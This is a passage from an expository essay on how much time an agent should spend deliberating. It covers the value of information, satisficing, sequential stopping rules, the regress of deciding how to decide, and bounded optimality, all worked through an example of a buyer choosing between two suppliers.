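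Health economists use the same quantity, which they call the expected value of perfect information, to decide whether a clinical trial could be worth its cost. Figures from the Scottish infertility trial that Dakin and Wordsworth reanalysed allow a rough calculation. If each birth is valued at £10,000, insemination had an expected net benefit of £239 per couple and a 28 percent chance of being the worse choice. If the uncertainty is roughly normal, these figures imply a standard deviation of about £410, and perfect information is worth about £71 per couple. For a health service expecting to treat 10,000 such couples, that comes to about £710,000. This decision alone could not justify a new trial costing more than that, and a cheaper one might still not be worthwhile, since no real trial removes all the uncertainty.

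The total depends on the number of couples because one trial would inform every later treatment. Similarly, an hour of the buyer's analysis may be worthwhile if the firm will use the result for ten contracts, even if it would not be for one.

### Fredkin's paradox

Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind* describes a puzzle that he credits to the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. The more equally attractive two options seem, the harder it can be to choose between them, although "the choice can only matter less". An article from WLRN, a Miami public radio station, says this seems to imply that hard decisions should be easy, since one could flip a coin.

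The table shows where this goes wrong. With a standard deviation of 10, a perfect calculation is worth 0.08 when one supplier's estimate is 20 units higher, 1.98 when it is 5 units higher and 3.99 when the estimates are equal. So for a given amount of error, calculation is worth most when the options seem equally good. Even when the estimates are equal, the suppliers actually differ by about eight units on average.

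Fredkin's conclusion is right when the estimates are close and the error in them is also small. If the standard deviation is 1, a perfect calculation is worth only 0.40, so the buyer may as well flip a coin unless calculating takes very little effort. The shopper choosing among cans of chickpeas is in this position. People who agonise over two excellent job offers may be making the mistake Fredkin described or behaving sensibly, depending on how much they still do not know about the jobs. It therefore makes sense to ask how wrong the estimates could be before concluding that the choice is unimportant because they are close.

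### Paying by the hour

Real analysis seldom produces an exact answer. Suppose each hour of analysis costs 0.2 units and gives the buyer a reading equal to D plus a random error. The errors have a standard deviation of 20 and are independent from hour to hour.

The error in a single reading has twice the standard deviation of the buyer's initial belief, so the buyer should give the reading a fifth of the weight. A first reading of 15 would move the mean from 0 to 3. Before the reading is known, the expected movement of the mean is zero, with a standard deviation of 4.47. The formula for a perfect calculation also works for an imperfect one if s is this standard deviation. The first hour is therefore worth 0.399 × 4.47 = 1.78, almost nine times its cost.

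If the buyer commits in advance to n hours and chooses at the end, the movement has a standard deviation of 10 × √(n / (n + 4)), which gives these results:

| Hours | Expected gain | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.78 | 0.20 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 2.30 | 0.40 | 1.90 |
| 3 | 2.61 | 0.60 | 2.01 |
| 4 | 2.82 | 0.80 | 2.02 |
| 5 | 2.97 | 1.00 | 1.97 |
| 8 | 3.26 | 1.60 | 1.66 |
| 36 | 3.78 | 7.20 | −3.42 |

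The best fixed plan is four hours of analysis. Three or five hours would be nearly as good, but the buyer would lose far more by doing none or by doing 36.

The buyer could instead decide after each reading whether to pay for another. A simple rule is to buy one more hour whenever that hour, considered alone, is worth more than 0.2. If the readings happen to cancel out, so that the mean stays at 0, a buyer following this rule stops only after 36 hours, having spent 7.2 units. That is nine times the cost of the best fixed plan, and more than the 3.99 units that a perfect calculation was worth at the start.

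Even so, each hour was worth buying at the time. After four hours with the mean still at 0, the standard deviation of D has fallen only to 7.1, and the next hour is worth 0.94. In the fixed plan, a fifth hour adds only 0.15, but that figure is an average over all the ways the first four readings might turn out. In many of them, one supplier is already so far ahead that a fifth reading would probably change nothing. The buyer whose mean is still 0 knows this has not happened. The value of the next hour then falls slowly, to 0.33 after 20 hours and 0.202 after 35. After 36 hours it is 0.197, and the buyer stops.

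The hours already spent do not count against the next one, because the buyer cannot get them back. The 36-hour run is bad luck, since at the outset the buyer would have seen only about an 8 percent chance that the mean would be within one unit of 0 after 36 readings.

Hay and colleagues prove that such runs cannot be typical of the best possible rule. Its expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation, which for the buyer is 3.99 / 0.2, or about 20 hours. This is because the best rule must do at least as well as choosing immediately, so its expected cost cannot exceed the value of perfect information.

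The limit applies only to the average. Hay and colleagues describe an agent choosing between an option that succeeds half the time and another that succeeds either a third or two thirds of the time, with each possibility equally likely. The agent can simulate the second option at a small loss of utility. As long as successes and failures stay balanced, the agent is exactly as uncertain as when it started, so if a simulation was worth running then, another is worth running now. The results can stay balanced for any given number of simulations, though the chance of this shrinks exponentially as the number grows. An agent can therefore lose more utility to simulation than the decision was worth, even if it was right to run each one.

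### Looking only one step ahead

The buyer's hour-by-hour rule treats each computation as if it were the last. Russell and Wefald used this assumption in their Othello program, which beat an alpha-beta opponent while examining far fewer positions. But they also showed that the assumption is "untenable in general". A single computation may not change the agent's mind even when two or three together could.

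Suppose the buyer starts with A ahead by 6 units and a standard deviation of 10. One hour of analysis is worth 0.19 units, but the buyer gives up 0.2 units to do it, so under the rule the buyer stops and chooses A. Two hours, however, are worth 0.45 units and the buyer gives up only 0.4, so the buyer should continue even though one hour alone is not worthwhile.

Hay and colleagues show that an agent using the one-step rule may stop calculating too early, but never continues when the best rule would have it stop. An agent using the best rule would therefore also have calculated for those 36 hours, so short-sightedness did not cause the long run. They also prove that stopping is best if the one-step rule would have the agent stop in every situation it could still reach. After 36 hours, no possible sequence of readings could make another hour worth 0.2, so an agent using the best rule would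 stop then too.

The loss from stopping too early can be large. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017) measured it in *Learning to select computations* with a simple prediction task, like guessing whether a share price will rise or fall. The agent earns 1 if it predicts correctly and loses 1 if it doesn't. Before predicting, it can see up to 29 pieces of evidence, with a deduction from its score for each. Each piece favours one outcome or the other, and is more likely to favour the outcome that is more likely to happen.

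The one-step rule does badly at this task because it considers only the value of the next piece of evidence. Suppose the agent initially treats every probability of a rise from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. If the first piece of evidence favours a rise, the probability of a rise becomes 2/3, and predicting one has an expected reward of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. A second piece will either raise the probability to 3/4 or bring it back to 1/2. Predicting a fall would not be better in either case, so the second piece has a one-step value of zero. An agent following the rule therefore stops after one piece, however little reward it would lose by gathering another. But two more pieces could both favour a fall and change the prediction. Together they are worth about 0.07, so an agent that loses only 0.001 of reward for each piece it gathers should continue.

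Callaway and colleagues compared the one-step rule with a rule of their own and with the best possible rule, which they could compute exactly because the task is so small. The value of computing should lie between the value of one more step and the value of perfect information, which are both easier to calculate. Their rule therefore estimates the value of continuing as a weighted mixture of the two, minus an allowance for the penalty on future computation. A search procedure tried 500 sets of weights and judged each by its average result over 2,500 practice rounds. The researchers then tested the chosen weights on 3,000 new rounds at each of a range of penalties.

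Their rule did 20.3 percent better than the one-step rule on average. The advantage ranged from 6.78 to 35.8 percent across the costs at which the best rule gathered more than one piece of evidence. Their rule was never more than 5.19 percent worse than the best rule, and the difference was not statistically significant when a piece of evidence cost more than 0.0025.

The researchers also tested how well the two values and the cost together predict the true value of continuing. When each piece of evidence had a cost of 0.001, the value of perfect information received most of the weight in the prediction. At 0.1, it received none, and the one-step value minus the cost predicted the true value perfectly. Looking one step ahead is therefore reasonable when the cost of calculation is high enough that the agent could justify only a step or two anyway. When the cost is low, an agent that stops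 because the next step looks useless may miss a long series of steps that together are well worth taking.

The learned rule had more than a million practice rounds on the same task it was tested on. A buyer making a single decision has no such practice, and working out the value of every possible series of readings would itself take time. But the buyer can at least check whether two, four or eight more hours would be worth their combined cost before deciding against buying another hour.

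## Choosing a rule for when to stop

Comparing the value of two, four or eight more hours of calculation takes work, so most people use a simpler rule. They stop when they find an option that is good enough, when one option is far enough ahead, or when the time they set aside runs out. Each rule assumes that the agent knows something specific about the choice, and it can fail badly when the agent doesn't.

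### Good enough

In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon proposed that agents with limited information and computing power look for a satisfactory option instead of the best one. He called this satisficing. In the usual version, the agent sets an aspiration level, examines options one at a time and takes the first that reaches that level. Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz (2006), in *Doing Better but Feeling Worse*, give the example of choosing a television programme from 400 channels. A maximizer checks them all and has little time left to watch anything, while a satisficer stops at the first acceptable programme.

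Weatherson uses the word more broadly, for any way of searching that responds to the time and effort involved, and notes that some philosophers use it for any procedure that does not optimize. Only the narrower sense, with an aspiration level, gives the agent a rule to follow.

The rule is incomplete until the agent has an aspiration level. Suppose a buyer is looking through a long list of suppliers, each equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100 units, and that examining one costs 2 units and reveals its exact value. If the best supplier so far is worth r, examining one more will improve on it by (100 − r)² / 200 on average. This equals the 2-unit cost at r = 80, so the buyer should take the first supplier worth 80 or more. On average, that takes five examinations and finds a supplier worth 90, for a net result of 80. Taking the first supplier on the list would net 48 on average.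 In this case, satisficing with the right aspiration level maximizes expected utility, once the utility includes the cost of searching.

Setting the level too high hurts the buyer more here than setting it too low. The buyer still nets 71 with a level of 50, but with a level of 95 has to examine 20 suppliers on average and nets only 57.5.

People who say they want the best seem to be worse off for it, though the evidence is less clear than its popularity suggests. Schwartz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Maximizing Versus Satisficing*, devised a questionnaire called the Maximization Scale and gave it to seven samples. People with higher scores were less happy, less optimistic and less satisfied with their lives, and more prone to regret and depression. Iyengar and colleagues then gave 11 items from the scale to 548 students at 11 American colleges and universities who were looking for their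 first jobs. The students answered in the autumn of their final year and were surveyed again in February and in May, when 56 percent responded.

The students in the top half of the scale found jobs paying $44,515 a year on average, compared with $37,085 for the bottom half. Yet they rated their satisfaction with the job at 7.02 out of 9, compared with 7.58 for the bottom half, and they felt worse throughout the search. They were also less satisfied than other students earning the same salary.

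The maximizers had no more interviews or job offers than the satisficers, so a longer search does not explain their higher pay. Iyengar and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the maximizers' greater use of rankings, career services and advice from family. The study therefore should not be read as a comparison of two stopping rules. The salary analysis also includes only slightly more than a hundred students.

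The scale itself is a bigger problem. Its reliability, a measure of how well the answers to its items agree with one another, was only 0.6 out of a possible 1. One item is about having a hard time finding clothes one really loves. Someone who agrees with it may simply be hard to please, which would also explain why they are less pleased with their job. This may be why the link with unhappiness disappears, as Weatherson warned, when researchers classify people differently.

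Satisficing has a more basic fault for the buyer with only two suppliers. It shortens a search through many options, but it is a poor way to separate two that the buyer has already found. Simon's rule requires the agent to see at once whether an option reaches the level. The buyer has only rough estimates, and is more likely to have overrated a supplier that seems to reach the level than one that doesn't. If both suppliers reach it, the buyer following the rule signs with whichever came first, even if the other is 20 units better.

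### Stopping without probabilities

The search example relied on knowing how the suppliers' values were distributed. In 2017 the economist Charles Manski worked out what an agent could do if it knew no probabilities, only that every payoff lies between a lower bound L and an upper bound U. *When and how to satisfice* (Hey, Permana and Rochanahastin, 2017) sets out and tests his theory.

Manski's agent wants to limit regret, which is the best payoff available minus what the agent ends up with after paying for deliberation. Without probabilities there is no average regret to minimize, so the agent chooses the plan whose worst possible regret is smallest. This is the minimax-regret rule. There are three kinds of plan:

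- **No deliberation.** The agent takes an arbitrary option and pays nothing. At worst it gets L when it could have had U, so its regret can be as large as U − L.
- **Optimizing.** The agent pays K and learns which option is best. Its regret is K.
- **Satisficing.** The agent pays k to find out whether any option reaches a chosen aspiration level. It can then raise or lower the level and pay k to ask again.

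A satisficing agent should always set the level halfway between the current bounds. If some option reaches it, the level becomes the new lower bound. If none does, it becomes the new upper bound. The range halves either way, so after M rounds the worst possible regret is

kM + (U − L) / 2ᴹ.

Another round makes sense as long as it shortens the range by at least k, the amount each question takes off the agent's payoff. Suppose the range is 100 units, each question halves it, and k is 5. The worst possible regret, including the loss from the questions, falls from 100 to 55 after one round, then to 35, 27.5 and 26.25, and rises to about 28 after a fifth. The agent should therefore plan on four rounds, unless finding the best option outright would reduce the payoff by less than 26.25.

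The plan is an elegant explanation of where aspiration levels come from, but it depends entirely on the two bounds. If the buyer admits that a supplier could be worth 1,000 units, the plan grows to seven rounds and begins by asking whether any supplier is worth 500, however unlikely that is. An agent with even a vague idea of the probabilities would ignore useful information by following this rule. The agent must also commit to the plan at the start, since someone who reconsiders after each answer may depart from it.

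Hey and colleagues gave 48 people 100 problems each. Every problem had five hidden payoffs between 1 and 100. A computer generated the payoffs by a method designed to leave participants unable to assign probabilities to them. Participants knew the bounds and the two costs. If they chose not to deliberate, they got the lowest payoff.

In the example from their instructions, the payoffs were 9, 18, 19, 55 and 75, a question cost 1 and a full search cost 10. Someone who did not deliberate would get 9, and someone who paid for the full search would get 65. Someone who asked whether any payoff reached 40, then whether any reached 70, and then stopped would get the lowest payoff above 70, which is 75, minus 2 for the questions, leaving 73. Someone who followed Manski's plan would ask six questions and end with 69.

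In 56 percent of the 4,800 decisions, participants chose the kind of plan the theory recommends. They skipped deliberation in half of all cases, although the theory recommends skipping it in only 17.5 percent. When the theory called for a full search, they did one less than 10 percent of the time. When it called for satisficing, they asked the recommended number of questions in only 14 percent of cases, and usually asked fewer. They did better at choosing aspiration levels, which rose and fell with the midpoint of the remaining range but tended to be somewhat above it.

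Despite these departures, participants earned an average of 31.8 units per problem, more than the 24.3 the theory predicted. Hey and colleagues suggest that participants may have assumed every payoff was equally likely and maximized expected payoffs on that basis. Permana (2018), in *Explaining Satisficing Through Risk Aversion*, reanalysed the data and found that this assumption predicts their aspiration levels better than Manski's rule, though participants also seemed to enjoy taking risks. So people may supply probabilities even when an experimenter tries to remove them. If the buyer is like these participants, it makes sense to look at rules that use probabilities from the start.

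### When the agent knows the size of the difference

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald devised a test for cases with only two possibilities, in which the analyst checks the evidence as it arrives and stops as soon as it is strong enough. Suppose the buyer knows that the suppliers differ by exactly 8 units, but not which is better. As before, each hour of analysis costs 0.2 units and gives a reading of D whose error has a standard deviation of 20.

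The buyer keeps a running total of the readings, S, in which positive readings favour A and negative ones favour B. If d is the size of the difference and v is the variance of the error in one reading, then

ln(odds that A is better) = 2 × d × S / v.

With d = 8 and v = 400, a total of 54 gives odds of almost nine to one, or a probability of about 90 percent. This is the best threshold for stopping. A lower one would lead to too many mistakes, each losing the buyer 8 units, and a higher one would take too long. If the buyer can stop at any moment, the analysis lasts 5.3 hours on average. A buyer who had to fix the number of hours in advance would need ten to be equally accurate, because they could not stop early when the readings were clear.

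The formula does not include the number of readings, so the threshold never changes. A total of 54 means a 90 percent probability whether it took four hours or forty to reach. If the total is back at zero after 36 hours, the odds are even, as they were at the start. A buyer who is certain that the suppliers differ by 8 units must attribute the lack of progress to chance and expect to need another 5.3 hours.

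### When the agent does not know the size

The real buyer's belief about D allows for both large and tiny differences. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018) showed in *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices* that an agent with this kind of belief should choose once the gap between its current estimates for the two options exceeds a threshold. Unlike Wald's, this threshold falls steadily and approaches zero.

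Fudenberg and colleagues give two reasons why the threshold falls. Each new reading is a smaller part of the total evidence, so it moves the estimates less. And an agent that is still undecided after a lot of evidence has learned that the options are probably about equally good. When the size of the difference between the options is unknown, both reasons apply, and the threshold on the running total falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the time spent. In a related model, where the agent knows how much is at stake but not how informative its evidence is, only the first reason applies, and the threshold eventually falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/√t.

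For late stages of the analysis, a simple formula gives the running total at which to stop:

b(t) ≈ 1 / [2c × (1/σ₀² + t/α²)].

Here c is the cost of an hour, σ₀² is the variance of the agent's initial belief about each option, and α² is the variance of the error in an hour's evidence about each option. If the buyer's uncertainty and error are split equally between the two suppliers, σ₀² is 50, α² is 200, and the formula becomes 500 / (t + 4).

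| Hours spent | Total needed if the difference is known to be 8 | Total needed if the difference is unknown | Gap between the estimates at that total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 54 | About 20 | 0.8 |
| 36 | 54 | About 12 | 0.3 |
| 96 | 54 | About 5 | 0.05 |

A buyer who reaches the falling threshold after 36 hours is only about 54 percent sure of having the better supplier, but by then has good reason to think the choice matters much less than it seemed to at the start. Someone used to Wald's test, or to ordinary standards of proof, may find 54 percent alarmingly low.

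After 36 readings that average zero, the standard deviation of D has fallen from 10 to 3.2. The expected difference between the suppliers has fallen from 8 units to 2.5, and the chance that the actual difference exceeds 10 units has fallen from one in three to less than one in 500. If one supplier were much better, 36 hours of readings would very probably have shown it, so a near-tie that lasts through a lot of good evidence is evidence that little is at stake.

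Spending a long time on the decision is not enough to show this. Suppose the error in each reading had a standard deviation of 200 instead of 20. After 36 hours, the standard deviation of D would still be 9.6, and the buyer would have learned almost nothing about the stakes. Someone who lies awake going over the same three facts also learns almost nothing, because each repetition contains the same error.

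When to stop also depends on how much the agent initially expects the options to differ. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that people should spend longer choosing between two houses than between two lunches, even if the difference in utility happens to be the same, because houses generally differ more and the person does not yet know that these two are close. An agent that wrongly expects houses to differ as little as lunches will stop too soon. If the buyer had started with a standard deviation of 1 for D, the first hour would have seemed worth only 0.02 units, and the buyer would not have opened the files.

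Comparing people's quick decisions with their slow ones can test whether they stop in this way. Under Wald's rule, quick and slow decisions are equally likely to be right, because the agent always stops at the same odds. When the agent doesn't know the size of the difference, quick decisions should be right more often, because large differences can be detected early while close calls take longer. Many laboratory experiments have found that slower choices are less accurate. Fudenberg and colleagues fitted several thresholds to data from such an experiment, and their own threshold described more of the participants than a constant threshold or an exponentially falling one did. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022) reports evidence from chess moves that also fits a model in which players are unsure how good their candidate moves are.

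A fixed threshold is still a decent rule of thumb. A buyer who stopped at a total of 54, without knowing the size of the difference, would net about 2.26 units on average, compared with 2.02 from the best plan with a fixed number of hours. Even if the suppliers were identical, the analysis would take only about seven hours on average. But the analysis occasionally runs long, and a fixed threshold then gives the buyer no reason to become more willing to stop.

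### Differences too small to matter

All the rules that use probabilities need some belief about D before the analysis begins. In 1954 the statistician Robert Bechhofer published a method that does not need one. The agent first chooses the smallest difference worth detecting. Anything smaller falls in the indifference zone, where the agent does not mind which option it gets. It then decides how reliably it wants to detect a difference of that size or larger, and calculates how much evidence this takes.

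For two options, the number of readings is

n = (z × σ / δ)²,

where δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, σ is the standard deviation of the error in one reading of the difference, and z is a number that depends on the reliability required (1.28 for 90 percent). After n readings, the agent takes the option that is ahead. If the true difference is at least δ, the agent has at least a 90 percent chance of choosing the better option. If it is smaller, the method promises nothing, and the agent has already said that it doesn't care.

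Because δ is squared, halving it quadruples the work. The table gives the hours the buyer would need at 90 percent reliability, rounded up. The last column shows what the plan would be worth under the buyer's original belief about D, though the method itself does not use that belief.

| Smallest difference to detect | Hours needed | Cost | Expected net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 1.4 | 1.78 |
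| 5 | 27 | 5.4 | −1.68 |
| 2 | 165 | 33 | −29.1 |
| 1 | 657 | 131.4 | −127.4 |

A buyer who looks only for differences of 10 units or more does nearly as well as with the best fixed plan. A buyer who insists on detecting a difference of 5 units would do better to toss a coin, and one who insists on detecting a difference of 1 unit would lose more than a hundred units in the attempt. Detecting such a small difference reliably takes hundreds of hours, and the buyer gains the unit only if the analysis changes the choice. The mistake is easy to make because 1 unit is worth five hours of the buyer's time, so the difference may seem worth detecting.

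The method is most useful when the agent has to justify its choice to people who do not share its beliefs, because anyone can check the guarantee. It wastes readings when the difference turns out to be large. If the first three all favour A by 40 units, the buyer learns little from the remaining four. One remedy is to run Wald's test as if the true difference were δ, which allows an early stop and keeps the guarantee for any larger difference.

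The indifference zone also differs from slack, which is a fixed amount of the main aim that an agent may give up to satisfy a secondary preference. The buyer uses the zone to decide how long to analyse, not to treat a supplier who ends up 3 units ahead as tied with the other.

### Time spent on close choices

People spend longer on close choices. In *The allocation of time in decision-making*, Chabris, Laibson and colleagues (2009) timed participants as they made 27 choices between an earlier and a later reward. They reasoned that someone whose estimates are rough but improve with thought should decide faster when one option is much better. A model based on this idea explained 54 percent of the variance in average decision times.

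A sensible rule would produce this pattern, but people may still take it too far. In *Irrational time allocation in decision-making*, Oud and colleagues (2016) found that when time was valuable, people spent too much of it on choices between options that differed little in reward. Participants did not respond to incentives to spend more time on the choices that mattered most. When the researchers cut off decisions that were taking too long, participants divided their time better.

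Hausfeld and Resnjanskij (2018) are more sympathetic to long deliberation. They found that people made more mistakes when their time had more valuable uses elsewhere. A rational agent would do the same, because extra accuracy is then not worth the time it takes. On their view, long deliberation over similar lotteries only appears to conflict with a rational use of time, because an agent cannot tell that two options are nearly equal until it has thought about them. Some of the time that looks wasted afterwards was therefore reasonably spent.

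This defence accounts well for the fact that close choices take longer, but it does less to explain why limiting people's time helped. If participants had already been dividing their time as well as they could, an outside limit should have made their choices worse or left them unchanged. The result suggests that when options stay nearly tied for a long time, people are slow to realise that a clear winner is unlikely to appear soon, so they keep deliberating.

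A time limit is a crude substitute for a falling threshold, but it is far easier to follow. Suppose the buyer reaches a ten-hour limit with the suppliers still tied. By the buyer's figures, the next hour is worth 0.55 units and uses up 0.2, which favours continuing, but those figures are only as reliable as the buyer's assumptions about the error in each reading. If the buyer's past decisions show that analysis beyond the tenth hour hardly ever changed the choice, that record is a better guide than the calculation, and it supports stopping at the limit.

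## Keeping the cost of deciding how to decide under control

A ten-hour limit saves the buyer from working out the value of each further hour, but the buyer still has to choose the limit. Choosing it well also takes time, so the buyer might first decide how long to spend choosing it, and before that, how long to spend on that decision. If every decision about how long to think needs another one before it, the buyer can never start.

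### The regress

In 1996 the economist John Conlisk gave this problem a notation, which Weatherson adopts. P is the original problem, treated as if solving it took no effort; for the buyer, it is the problem of which supplier has the higher expected utility. F adds the effort of deliberation to a problem, so F(P) is the problem of how much analysis the buyer should do before choosing. For a buyer who fixes the number of hours in advance, the answer was four, but F(P) leaves out the effort of calculating that answer. F²(P) includes that effort, and is the problem of how long to spend working out the number of hours. Solving that problem takes effort too, so the series P, F(P), F²(P), … never ends.

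Economists who allow for the cost of deliberation usually stop at F(P). They need to justify stopping there, because F(P) may be harder than P, and an agent that can't solve P can't be expected to solve a harder problem. In *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, the philosopher Hanti Lin describes the task as explaining why it is rational to stop at some finite level, as people do every day.

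F(P) is sometimes easier than P. In *Cognitive Economics*, Miles Kimball calls working out how long to spend on a decision "almost always a strictly harder decision than the original", but Lipman's box is an exception. Finding the digit with a pencil would take a very long time, but one multiplication shows that knowing it is worth only $10. F(P) is easy there because the agent can only do the whole calculation or none of it. F(P) gets hard when there are many possible calculations and the value of each depends on which others the agent does.

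Conlisk stopped because F²(P) and later problems seem too convoluted to matter. Weatherson replies that a problem can be convoluted to state and still have serious consequences. A better reason to stop is that the stakes often shrink from one level to the next. Suppose the buyer would have guessed eight hours. That plan nets 1.66 units and the best plan nets 2.02, so solving F(P) perfectly would add only 0.36, which is less than the value of two hours. If the guess had been two hours, the gain would be only 0.12. But a guess of 36 hours would be 5.44 units worse than the best plan, so ignoring the higher levels is safe only for an agent whose first guess is reasonable.

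### Taking every level at once

Lipman (1991) accepts the whole series in *How to Decide How to Decide How to* and continues it past every finite level. The next problem includes P, F(P), F²(P) and all the rest, the one after that adds deliberation about that problem, and so on. He shows that the series, continued far enough, yields a model of all the options the agent perceives, including every way of improving its own perceptions. The agent in that model must choose the option it perceives as best, so a limited agent can be described as one that optimizes without contradiction.

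This is useful to an economist building a model, but it doesn't help the buyer much. A buyer who wrongly thinks stopping is best will stop. Thorstad also doubts that such a long series of problems is very relevant to a bounded agent, since each level takes more effort to solve and soon brings little benefit.

Thorstad treats choosing a supplier and deciding when to stop analysing as separate problems, and he extends this to each further level of deciding how to decide. An agent faces a problem only if it can do something about it, which for people probably means the first few levels. At some levels it may be right to do nothing, because thinking there would take too much effort and be too unreliable. The philosopher Jon Elster proposed escaping the regress by satisficing at some level. Thorstad objects that an agent may have to deliberate about where to set the aspiration level, so the regress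 would continue.

### Following a procedure without deriving it

In *Deciding How to Decide* (1991), Holly Smith asked whether there is a regress problem at all. An endless series of questions causes trouble only if an agent has to answer the question at each level before it may act on the level below.

Weatherson holds that a rational agent follows the procedure that in fact solves F(P), but doesn't have to work out that this is the solution or follow the procedure for that reason. Philosophers call such a standard externalist, because whether an agent meets it can depend on facts the agent is unaware of. Weatherson borrows an example from the economist Frank Knight, in which a boy picks berries for as long as more berries seem worth the effort. The boy can do this perfectly rationally without drawing any utility curves.

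One argument for this view is that a finite agent can't consult a further rule about how to apply each rule it uses, so any theory has to let it follow some rules without one, but this doesn't show which ones. Weatherson's argument for F(P) uses Conlisk's imaginary Martian economists, who assume that agents know all the facts but can't always compute what follows from them. Suppose there is a prize for saying correctly whether a complicated sentence is a logical truth, and a computer will give the answer for a small fee. The best possible act is to announce the right answer without paying, but someone who can't work it out would need luck to do that. Dr. Jill would also need luck to prescribe whichever of A and C is the cure. If her ignorance is a good reason to judge her by expected utility instead of the actual outcome, the other agent's limited computing power is an equally good reason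 to approve of paying the fee.

The parallel also suggests why the series can stop there. Dr. Jill may be unsure exactly what her credences are, but few decision theorists would say she must solve a further problem about that uncertainty before she can act rationally.

It is less clear which procedure "in fact" solves F(P). If D is 4, the buyer's best option is to sign with A immediately, since this gets the better supplier and takes no time. But a buyer who did so without any analysis would only have been lucky. Weatherson excludes luck by requiring the agent's rules to lead to the right choice non-accidentally, and by appealing to long-run results. The standard then has to apply to a procedure's performance over many decisions, so we need to say which decisions.

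### Choosing a program instead of an action

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, define a standard that covers many decisions from the start. They imagine a designer who has a particular machine and knows how likely it is to encounter each of various environments. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that could run on the machine has a higher value of

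Σ Pr(E) × V(program, machine, E).

The sum is over the environments E, and V is the utility of what happens when the machine runs the program in E. The formula needs no separate term for time spent thinking, because a program that thinks for too long acts too late, which lowers V. A chess program that searches every line to the end would choose the right move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and would lose on time. At least one of the chess programs that fit in a computer's memory must have the best expected score under tournament rules, and that program may contain no reasoning about how long to think.

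Russell and Subramanian identify the best program in some simple cases. The designer has a set of ready-made procedures, each with a known running time and quality, meaning the expected reward from acting on its output. If there is a fixed deadline, the machine should run the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. If each second reduces utility by a constant amount, it should run the procedure with the highest quality after subtracting the loss over its running time.

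If the deadline is uncertain, it can be better to run several procedures, starting with a quick one so that some answer is ready early. In one simulation, a mail sorter had to read the address on each letter before the next one arrived. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence of neural networks performed about 7 percent better than the best single network on the same hardware. A buyer whose manager may demand an answer at any moment should likewise make a provisional choice from the prices before opening the delivery records.

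The definition counts the time a program takes to run, but not the designer's work in finding it. The designer is bounded too, so the regress could start again with that work. Russell and Subramanian show that the work is manageable in their simple cases, and that a designer can learn the procedures and their qualities from experience. With high probability, the learned program falls short of the best one by no more than the error in the procedures plus twice the error in the estimates of their quality.

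They expect exact bounded optimality to be hard to achieve for larger sets of programs, so they also propose a weaker standard. Roughly, a program meets it if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it would do at least as well as any rival on the original machine. One such program runs the best procedure for a one-second deadline, then the best for two seconds, four, eight and so on. If a signal announces the deadline, this program on a machine four times as fast does at least as well as a program designed for that particular kind of deadline does on the original machine.

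The designer must also decide which group of environments to include. The buyer's contract belongs to the group of all purchases, the group of supply contracts, and the group of choices between two firms with good records, and a different program may be best for each. If the group contains only this contract, "sign with A" is again the best program. The definition takes the group as given. In practice, the group should be broad enough to include past decisions whose results the buyer knows, but narrow enough that those decisions resemble the new one.

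### How hard it is to find the best plan

Computer scientists have worked out how hard it is to plan deliberation in several precisely defined cases. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. No known method solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the instance's size. Conitzer and Sandholm (2003), in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, prove that three problems are at least this hard:

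- **Dividing time among calculations.** A newspaper company has a few hours to improve its delivery routes in three cities, and knows exactly how much any amount of time on each city would save. Finding out whether some division of the time reaches a given total saving is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard but a proposed division is easy to check. It is hard because a calculation may achieve nothing for hours and then a lot. In their example, a company with five hours can do best by dividing them between the first two cities, while one with six should spend them all on the third. If every extra hour is worth no more than the one before, the problem becomes easy.
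- **Choosing which option to examine first.** A robot can dig for gold, silver or copper, but has time to test only some of the sites. Choosing the first test is NP-hard even if each option has at most one test, each test has two possible results, and the only possible values are −1, 0 and 1.
- **Choosing questions to identify the situation.** An agent can ask a limited number of questions to find out what situation it is in. Deciding whether any plan of questioning reaches a given expected utility is NP-hard even if the situation fixes every answer. If the answers can vary at random, it is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory.

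These results concern methods that always find the best plan, however large the problem. Conitzer and Sandholm do not intend them as an argument against reasoning about how to reason. The buyer has two suppliers and one kind of analysis, and could find the best fixed plan by comparing a few rows in a table. A buyer with forty suppliers and a dozen possible tests for each should settle for a reasonable plan.

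Christopher Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, study an agent that acts in a series of steps, such as a Mars rover with a sandstorm approaching. At each step, the rover can follow its current plan or spend the time improving it. They prove that finding the best way to alternate between thinking and acting takes at most polynomially longer than running the planning method to the end. The theorem only limits how much harder optimal reasoning about reasoning can be than the reasoning itself, although Sezener cites it as proof that reasoning about reasoning is harder.

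The result is still not much use to the rover. The proof works by running the planning method until it finishes, recording every stage, and then calculating when the rover should have stopped to act, so it saves no computation. The proof also assumes that the progress of planning is known in advance. Lin and colleagues therefore use approximations that look one step ahead, like Russell and Wefald's. Sezener similarly concludes that, in practice, perfect control of one's thinking is often worse than none, while a little control can be better than either.

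### Advice in the middle of deliberating

Suppose the buyer has worked for three hours and wonders whether to continue. Telling the buyer to follow whichever procedure in fact solves F(P), or to "run the bounded-optimal program", doesn't help, because the buyer doesn't know which one that is. This is the most serious objection to the externalist answer, at least for anyone who wants advice.

An externalist can fairly reply that the standard is a criterion of right choice, not a procedure, but the buyer still needs a procedure. Weatherson, drawing on Russell, suggests approaching the problem as a designer would. A designer who knew that a machine had limited computing power would give it simple rules and some information about when they fail. The machine could then follow the rules without justifying them each time, and calculate further when it detected a warning sign.

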